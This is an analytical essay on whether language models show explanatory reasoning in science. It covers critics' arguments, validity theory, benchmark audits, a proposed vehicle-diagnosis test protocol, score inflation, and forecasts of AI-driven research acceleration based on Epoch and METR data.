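Two critics argue that language models have more fundamental limits than these results show. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models learn to predict what a person would say, whereas intelligence requires predicting what will happen. He argued that without a goal, a model has no standard that makes one response better than another. He and David Silver had written in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that existing human data cannot capture new theorems and scientific breakthroughs, so machines will have to learn from the results of their own actions.

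The premise is true, but as with Zahavy's argument about Einstein, it doesn't imply that a system trained on human data cannot make a discovery. Developers also now go beyond imitation by using reinforcement learning to reward models for correct mathematics and working programs, which gives the models the kind of standard Sutton asks for. His argument therefore applies best to a model trained only to continue text.

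The proofs of 2026 count against the general claim that systems built on language models can't discover anything. They count less against Sutton's own view, because he told Patel that mathematics is about working out consequences, whereas people have to learn how the empirical world behaves. ART is closer to what he has in mind, and there human scientists in a laboratory provided the feedback from the world.

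In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins recalls BACON, a 1980s AI program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON worked from data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide which observations mattered and separate the signal from the noise. Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed domains such as protein folding, where scientists no longer dispute what the basic entities are. At the frontier, he argues, scientists have to settle what to look for and what counts as a result, and they do this in a community that develops its own language. People absorb that language by living and working in the group, while a language model has only the text the group writes.

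ART can't refute his view, because he classes molecular biology as a closed domain, or what he calls "hypernormal" science. But it does make his boundary look less sharp. The brief asked for new enzyme systems without listing every feature that might matter, and an agent decided that a stretch of repeats beside one enzyme was worth investigating, so in a small way it decided what to look for.

Collins also doesn't distinguish proposing a result from establishing it. He prefers to say that Kepler's laws were "established", which takes a community, although one person proposed them. Mestre's unpublished finding wasn't established, but he could still have inferred it correctly. A model could likewise show explanatory reasoning by proposing a good explanation, even if scientists still had to argue about it.

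The survey offers some support for Collins's view. Scientists rated AI hypotheses lowest in the social sciences, where researchers disagree most about basic concepts. Bao and colleagues offer that disagreement as a possible explanation, but the differences in ratings were small. A stronger test would be whether a model can propose a measurement or concept that researchers adopt in a field where they still disagree about what to measure. Neither the mathematical proofs nor ART shows a model doing that. Collins would also have to say beforehand which fields count as open, or he could call any field closed once a machine had succeeded in it.

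## A test that combines the controls

A model can pass each kind of test described so far without comparing explanations. The ways it can do so differ between tests, so a tester can rule out many of them by combining methods. Psychologists have studied how to justify claims about an ability from a test score since the 1950s, and their work helps in deciding which controls matter most.

### Arguing from a score to a claim

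Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a questionnaire whose scores predict how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. A tester can use the questionnaire to predict sweating without knowing what it measures. But a tester who says it measures proneness to anxiety has to consider other interpretations, such as academic ambition, since ambitious students also dread failing. Cronbach and Meehl would look for results that fit only one interpretation. If the scores also correlate with how tense a student's friends think he is, but hardly at all with his career aims, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation. Similarly, a tester who thinks a model compares explanations needs results that a shortcut would not produce.

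*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways a test can go wrong. It can be too narrow and miss part of the ability, as a multiple-choice quiz does when it doesn't test whether someone can generate hypotheses. It can also be too broad, so that something irrelevant raises or lowers the score. A sight-reading exam is too easy for a musician who has already practised the piece, and a history exam written in difficult prose is too hard for a poor reader who knows the history. Contamination makes a test too easy for a language model in the same way that practising the piece does for the musician. Some of the altered problems that models failed may have been too hard for irrelevant reasons, like the history exam.

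Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed writing out the steps from a score to a conclusion and judging whether each is plausible. For a test of diagnosis, the steps might be:

1. The marking is correct.
2. The model would score about the same on other cases of this kind.
3. It earned the score by comparing explanations.
4. It would do the same with real faults.

*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's method, recommends concentrating on the most questionable assumptions, which here means the third step. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that good evidence for every step may still not support the conclusion. If one study tests a model on its own and another tests a product that gives the same model a search engine, the second study doesn't continue the first one's argument, because it tests a different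 system.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, objects that Kane's method doesn't define "reasoning". He would first write down how reasoning relates to other abilities, such as working memory, then check whether scores on the corresponding tests correlate as expected. The six requirements taken from philosophy supply some of the missing definition. Correlations are less informative than changing one feature of a question and seeing what happens to the answer, because newer models tend to do better on almost everything, so scores on two unrelated tests can rise together.

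### What audits of benchmarks have found

Few benchmarks have a full argument of this kind. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies published without peer review, so current practice may differ.

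Repairing a benchmark can introduce new faults. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) checked 12 multiple-choice sets for leaked questions, shortcuts and bad writing, and examined earlier attempts to repair such sets. For MMLU-Pro, for example, a language model wrote extra options for MMLU's exam questions. This lowered scores as intended, but some of the options meant to be wrong were implausible and others were correct. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar failure. A model trained on the answer options alone scored 87% on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and 93% on a cleaned-up version of it.

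Balepur and colleagues regard it as mostly harmless when a model infers a missing question from the answer options and then answers it. Given "soda can", "motor oil", "medicine" and "Styrofoam plates", for example, a model might work out that the question is about recycling. Their view is reasonable for a test of general knowledge, but the same kind of inference would be a problem here. A model that sees "flat battery", "thick oil", "empty tank" and "failed starter" can easily guess that a car won't start and name the most common cause, without any of the evidence that the test is about.

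Tests that edit questions can also fail because of simple technical errors. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found that one of their own edits never reached the prompt on two benchmarks, so any model would have looked perfectly stable. In another run, their program could read only 44% of a model's answers and marked the rest wrong. A tester should compare the prompts actually sent and report how many answers the program could read.

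### Threats and controls

| Threat | Control | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | New cases, with the answers sealed until the model has replied | The developer may keep the questions after the first use |
| Semantic duplicates | A new arrangement of parts in every case, and a search of public text for near copies | Nobody outside can search secret training data |
| Surface cues | A run with the options alone; the same options in both versions of a pair, with different right answers | Cues in the evidence, such as an odd sentence in every edited case |
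| Familiar templates | Clues that change each other's meaning; some types of fault held back for the final round | The model may know a general method, which could be legitimate reasoning |
| Lenient grading | A program checks the fault and a numerical prediction; experts mark written reasons without knowing who wrote them | A right answer for a wrong reason |
| Weak prompting | Several prompts tuned on practice cases, with room to write out steps | A better prompt may exist |

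Automatic graders need particular care because they could give marks to a diagnosis just for being fluent. *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026), which examines programs that grade reasoning about computer code, reports that these programs tend to accept plausible but unverified steps.

### The protocol

Suppose the tester writes a program to simulate vehicle electrics. For each case, the program connects ordinary parts in a new way, picks a fault and calculates what a mechanic would observe. Knowing how batteries and starters work still helps, but no manual describes this vehicle. The tester keeps only cases in which one fault explains the observations much better than any other. The tester then stores the answers and some further measurements where the developer can't access them.

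Some cases present the evidence in stages:

1. After a freezing night, turning the key produces only a click. A flat battery is the early favourite.
2. The battery stays at 12.5 volts while the driver turns the key. This makes a flat battery very unlikely and favours a failed starter.
3. A spare cable laid straight from the battery to the starter makes the engine turn. The starter works, so the best remaining explanation is corrosion in the usual cable.

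After each stage, the model lists its candidate explanations and its confidence in each. It sees a list of options only at the end. The early favourite should turn out to be right in half of the staged cases, so that a model can't do well by always switching its answer. A separate run should supply all the evidence at once, to distinguish a failure to revise from a lack of knowledge.

The model must also predict a reading it hasn't seen. With the usual cable back in place and the key turned, a meter across the cable should show most of the battery's voltage if the cable is corroded, and almost none if the starter has failed. The program compares the prediction with the sealed reading.

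Other cases come in pairs with the same answer options. In the original version, the battery's voltage collapses when the driver turns the key, so the familiar explanation is right. In the altered version, the voltage holds steady, so a different explanation is right. A model that ignores the evidence gets at most one of the two right if it always picks the same option, and gets both right at most a quarter of the time if it picks at random. The tester should therefore report the share of pairs with two correct answers as well as the accuracy on each version.

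A run with the options alone is still worth doing, but as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out, success with part of the input shows only that a cue exists, not that models use it when they have the full input. To test whether they do, the tester can move the cue without changing the evidence, for instance by making a wrong option the longest. A third version of each case, reworded and with an irrelevant fact added, shows how often the model changes its answer when nothing relevant has changed.

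Cases with no good option need a different precaution. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the right answer to exam questions with "None of the other answers". The models, all now old, lost an average of 57% of their accuracy on the public MMLU and 50% on an unpublished set. Because the drop was almost as large on the unpublished questions, recall of the published ones can't explain most of it, although Sánchez Salido and colleagues take it as a sign that models rely on recall. Some models scored far below chance, which suggests that they avoided "none". The protocol should offer "none of these" in every question, make it the right answer in one out of five, and count both how often a model chooses it wrongly and how often it misses it.

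Finally, vehicle electricians should answer the same cases with the same information and tools, and no electrician should see two versions of one case. Comparisons with people are often poorly documented. *HumanVQA* (2026) found that 49 of 101 benchmark reports for models that handle images and text gave a human baseline, and only one of the 49 stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, calls for reports to include the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they had. Testers should also run a simple program that always names the most common fault for the first symptom, since its score helps to estimate how often a retriever would pass.

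### Predictions made in advance

The tester should publish the following before any model sees the cases:

| Measure | Counts for retrieval or a shortcut | Counts for explanatory reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Altered evidence | Accuracy falls at least ten points further than the electricians' does, and most errors repeat the original answer | Accuracy falls by less than ten points |
| Staged evidence | The model keeps the early favourite after the evidence has turned against it | It drops the favourite in those cases and keeps it in the others |
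| No good option | It names the familiar fault | It answers "none", and seldom does so when a good option exists |
| New prediction | It does no better than the simple program | It does better, and its prediction follows from the fault it named |

The ten-point threshold is a judgment call, and a stricter tester could use five. A model that changes its answer as often after an irrelevant fact as after a relevant one is unstable, which isn't evidence of either explanatory reasoning or retrieval. If the rows support different conclusions, the tester should report a mixed result and list the requirements the model met.

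### How many cases?

The calculation depends on the pairs in which the model gets exactly one version right. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that only these pairs carry information about which version is easier for the model. If *d* is their share of all pairs and *g* is the gap to detect, the number of pairs needed is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,d}{g^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size *g*. If the model gets exactly one version right in 30% of pairs, detecting a ten-point gap requires 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.01, or about 236 pairs. It requires 157 pairs at 20% and 392 at 50%. Small tests can detect only large gaps. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect the limits of their permissions, has 45 paired scenarios per comparison, and the smallest gap it can reliably detect is between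 about 18 and 42 points.

Suppose that the tester uses 240 pairs and gets these results:

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 144 | 48 |
| **Original wrong** | 24 | 24 |

The model got 80% of the original cases right and 70% of the altered ones, a gap of ten points with a 95% interval from about 3 to 17. Suppose the altered cases are no harder, so that the model is equally accurate on both versions of a pair unless it uses a shortcut, and that the shortcut always gives the familiar answer. The gap then equals the share of pairs on which the model used a shortcut, about 10%.

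The electricians' results matter because the altered cases may be harder. If the electricians' accuracy also drops by ten points, the model's drop is no longer evidence of a shortcut. Showing that the model's drop is ten points larger than theirs takes about 470 pairs, because the uncertainty in the two drops adds up. This assumes that the electricians' answers vary as much as the model's.

Showing that there is no large gap also takes enough cases, because failing to find a gap doesn't show that there isn't one. To conclude that the gap is under ten points, the tester needs the whole 95% interval to lie below ten. With 240 pairs, the interval extends about seven points either side of the observed gap, so the observed gap must be below about three points. A model with no real gap would meet that condition about 80% of the time.

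These figures assume that the pairs are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the margin of error three times as large, so the questions gave only as much information as about 1,030 independent ones. Likewise, ten edits to each of 24 vehicles would give much less information than one edit to each of 240. Asking the model each question several times reduces another source of noise. In Miller's made-up example with 198 questions, taking ten answers to each instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5.

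### What the controls cost

Sealed cases become less useful with repeated use. A company that runs a model on its own servers receives every question the tester sends. It may never train on them, but *Measuring what Matters* notes that developers who keep working to improve a score end up with methods suited to that particular test. The program can easily produce new vehicles, but people still have to answer the questions about them. The 240 pairs and 120 cases with no good option make 600 questions, so collecting one human answer to each takes 100 hours at ten minutes per question.

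Secrecy also makes the test harder to criticise. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends disclosing how the questions were made, who wrote them and how the testers checked for contamination, but not necessarily the live questions. Testers could publish each set after retiring it, which would let outsiders look for bad questions but would rule out using that set again.

Making the cases novel also makes them less realistic. A simulation can include only faults that someone thought to list, and its meters give false readings only if someone programs them to. Real workshop records include unforeseen faults and false readings, but they are also full of familiar patterns, and the recorded diagnosis may be wrong. A small set of recent records would usefully supplement the simulated cases. If a model revises its diagnosis in the simulation but not with real records, the simulated result doesn't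 support the claim about real faults, which is step four of the Kane-style argument.

Strict controls can also make a capable model look worse than it is. A model that meets each of the six requirements 90% of the time, independently, will meet all six in the same case only 53% of the time. Unfamiliar wiring diagrams, a rigid answer format or a ban on calculators can lower the score further for reasons unrelated to explanation, which is what Messick calls irrelevant difficulty. The tester can limit this by scoring each requirement separately, letting the model correct a badly formatted answer, and checking beforehand that it can read the diagrams. If it can't read them, a low score isn't evidence of poor explanatory reasoning.

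## What the evidence means for forecasts of scientific discovery

To forecast scientific discovery from test scores, people fit a trend to the scores of successive models and choose a threshold, such as 90% on a set of research problems. They then assume that a model that reaches the threshold can do the work the test stands for. Scores from the next few models will show whether the trend was right, but the assumption is harder to check, because a model can reach the threshold when predicted and still be unable to do the work.

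### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks make poor trend lines because new models soon score close to 100% on them. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore merges 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. It gives each model *m* a capability C and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best fit the published scores:

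$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\left(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\right)$$

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α<sub>b</sub> controls how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI fits a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models. For 12 November 2026, it gives 168.0, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.05. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 three days before that date. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174, five points above the previous record, but call the result "just one data point". The score is almost exactly at the top of the interval, and a new record should score that high about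 one time in 20 even if the trend hasn't changed. Epoch AI had also just revised its scoring method, which moved scores by about a point on average.

The index is weak evidence about explanatory reasoning. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning tasks, and Epoch AI's separate indices cover software engineering and mathematics. The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's abilities. Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that uses images, so a model could also be worse at explaining observations than its overall score suggests.

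Ho and colleagues checked the index against the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, so this doesn't show that the index predicts discoveries. It may not predict ordinary office work well either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

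### METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures, which come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index:

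| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two interpretations of the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores would overstate some of their progress.

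Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The public scores fit more than one explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one, fits quite well. The difference matters to forecasters because a one-off jump doesn't repeat. Random variation can also look like acceleration. When Ho and colleagues simulated histories with no acceleration, their method still detected acceleration 38% of the time.

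METR's estimate provides little evidence about empirical explanation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. AI research involves explanation, such as working out why a training run failed, but researchers can also make progress by trying many changes and keeping those that raise a score.

A smaller experiment has the same limitation. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning models, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this good evidence that Fable 5 helps more on that task. But participants could check each change by timing the program, so nobody had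 to choose between rival explanations of why it was slow.

### How inflation misleads a forecast

Suppose the best score on a set of research problems rises from 40 to 60 in a year, and the threshold is 90. If the score keeps rising by 20 points a year, it will reach 90 in another 1.5 years. But if half the rise came from contamination or from practice on similar questions, the real level is 50 and the real gain is 10 points a year, so reaching 90 would take another 4 years. The first forecast is too early because the inflated score overstates both the current level and the yearly gain.

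If the score started the year at S<sub>0</sub> and gained g points, a share i of which was inflation, the time left to a threshold T is

$$t=\frac{T-S_0}{(1-i)\,g}-1$$

| Share of the rise that was inflation | Real level now | Real yearly gain | Years to reach 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 55 | 15 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 4 |
| 75% | 45 | 5 | 9 |

The forecaster might never notice the error. If inflation continues at 50%, the published score will still reach 90 in 1.5 years, when the real level is only 65. Anyone who checks only the score will see that the forecast came true and trust the method more.

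Constant inflation distorts forecasts much less than growing inflation. If both scores were ten points too high, the real level rose from 30 to 50, and the threshold is 2 years away instead of 1.5. A forecaster most needs to know whether inflation has grown, and could find out by giving old and new models the same sealed problems. Ten points is realistic for one benchmark, since training on reworded murder mysteries at a plausible rate raised scores by about that much. A single leak would barely change an index of 41 benchmarks, but training on benchmark-style questions in general could raise many of the scores together.

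### Forecasts that were too slow

Other errors make forecasts predict progress that is too slow. A weak prompt or a missing tool can hide an ability. GPT-4, for example, solved scrambled-alphabet problems only after it could run code. Public scores also lag behind those of companies' unreleased models. If an unreleased model is half a year ahead on the trend of 20 points a year, it already scores 70, and the threshold is one year away instead of 1.5.

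Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out describing Anthropic's progress as a single jump followed by the old pace. The public models alone would allow that description. He also notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Trends can also break. Ho and colleagues found that a trend line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models, probably because reasoning models arrived just then. Joel Becker of METR, in a talk summarised by AI Engineer, treats straight-line trends as useful defaults because they have held through large changes in scale, but he allows that they could break in either direction.

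Mathematics offers a check on earlier forecasts. In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP, 2025) asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), and a 20% chance by 2030, according to Bazir. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with Claude about 14 months after the survey.

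If the yearly chance is constant, a 20% chance by the end of 2030 implies about a 5% chance for those 14 months. One surprise of that size isn't enough to conclude that the experts were generally too cautious. But according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the top quartile of experts gave an 81% chance by 2040 and the bottom quartile 30%. On the same assumption, these imply about 12% and 3% for the first 14 months, so the proof was about four times as likely under the higher forecast.

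Whether a forecast was right also depends on its definition of success. Metaculus (2024), a forecasting site, asked when an AI operating independently would settle a Millennium Prize Problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median answer from 17 forecasters was December 2035. The proof that meets LEAP's definition would not meet Metaculus's, because Alpöge guided Claude's approach.

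### From proofs to experiments

Forecasts that were too slow for mathematics may not be too slow for biology, where a hypothesis needs an experiment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model of AI research that can show the difference. Progress R depends on researchers' labour L and on experiments K:

$$R=L^{a}K^{1-a}$$

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on its report, gives the two equal weight, so a is 0.5. Labour must then speed up by the square of the desired gain in the speed of algorithmic progress. For Anthropic's models to improve twice as fast overall, its algorithms would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast, because computing power also contributes and wasn't the source of the acceleration. That would require labour to go four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, since new ideas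 get harder to find.

The same tenfold increase in labour could produce much less progress in a laboratory. If experiments have 80% of the weight, a is 0.2, and ten times the labour yields only about 1.6 times the progress. The 80% is made up and isn't an estimate for biology, but it shows why a forecaster can't apply one field's speed-up to another without asking how much depends on experiments.

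Better explanatory reasoning could loosen this limit by reducing the number of experiments needed. Suppose that one of ten hypotheses is true and each takes three weeks to test. A laboratory that tests them in random order needs 5.5 tests on average, or 16.5 weeks. If a model always ranked the true hypothesis first, the laboratory would need one test, or three weeks.

In the LEAP expert survey, the question closest to empirical discovery is about medicines. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the top quartile of experts expect AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the bottom quartile expect 10%. Even an accurate forecast would reveal little about explanatory reasoning, because sales also depend on trials and prices, and a program that screens molecules can find one that works without explaining the disease. Other LEAP questions covered AI in physics,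 materials science and medicine papers, but how widely scientists use AI doesn't show what it discovers.

Forecasters lack evidence of predictive validity, which is how well a test score predicts the later success it is meant to predict. To get it, testers could give several models the same unexplained observations, store their explanations and wait for the experiments. This would be slow and need many cases. If one model explained 5% of them correctly and another 10%, testers would need about 430 cases per model to show the difference reliably. Findings published after a model's training cutoff are a quicker substitute because the experiments are already done, though the model may have read something close to the answer.

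### Does a forecaster need to know the process?

Becker's case for straight-line forecasts doesn't depend on how models reach their answers. If scores have risen steadily for years, a forecaster can extend the trend without deciding whether the models reason, just as people could predict eclipses before they understood gravity. The proofs of 2026 support this view, since they are correct whatever process produced them.

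Sutton, Collins and Zahavy infer limits on discovery from the way language models learn. If any of them is right, progress should stall on some kinds of problem even as average scores rise. Forecasters can also doubt a trend without taking a view on how models think. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's time-horizon benchmark isn't designed well enough for its role as an indicator of AI progress.

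A made-up example helps to locate the disagreement. Two models take a test in which 80% of the problems are of a familiar kind. The forecast concerns a field in which only 20% are:

| | Familiar problems | New kinds of problem | Total on the test | Total in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 10% | 78% | 27% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 78% | 72% |

A forecaster can't tell the models apart by their total test scores, although one would be far more useful in the field. Separate scores on new kinds of problem would let the forecaster distinguish them without knowing how they reach their answers. Test performance is therefore enough for a forecast when the test problems resemble those the forecast covers.

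Forecasters of scientific discovery can seldom test models on problems like the ones they want to forecast, because nobody knows what the important questions of 2030 will look like. They have to extrapolate from other problems, and evidence about how a model reaches its answers helps them judge how far. For example, a network that predicted planets' orbits very well failed when researchers tested it on forces. A limit that critics infer from how models reach their answers matters to a forecast only if it implies that models will keep failing at a kind of problem that forecasters can describe.

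### What safety thresholds need

Some AI companies have committed to extra precautions once their models reach a stated level of research ability. Cotra describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. It is met when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

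A model that doubles the rate of progress in one science by trial and error puts the same pressure on safety work as a model that doubles it by comparing explanations. The difference matters when a company has to judge whether the speed-up will continue on unfamiliar problems or spread to other sciences.

The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they do. Inflated scores trigger precautions too early, while weak prompting can let a company miss a threshold that its model has crossed. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the company should take precautions whenever the probability of a crossing exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. Suppose the probability is 50% before testing, weak prompting makes a capable model fail the test 20% of the time, and a model below the threshold always fails. A failed test then leaves a 17% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, so the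 company should still take precautions. To bring the chance below the 5% cutoff, the test must miss fewer than one capable model in 20.

A test accurate enough for forecasting has to include the strongest unreleased model, good tools and prompts tuned for the task. It also needs problems that the model can't yet solve. According to Understanding AI, when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, METR could no longer put a firm upper limit on the model's ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this is becoming a general problem, and that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

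Asking staff how much AI helps them is an unreliable way to find out. Reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size and framing and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Warnings also have to come early enough to act on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.
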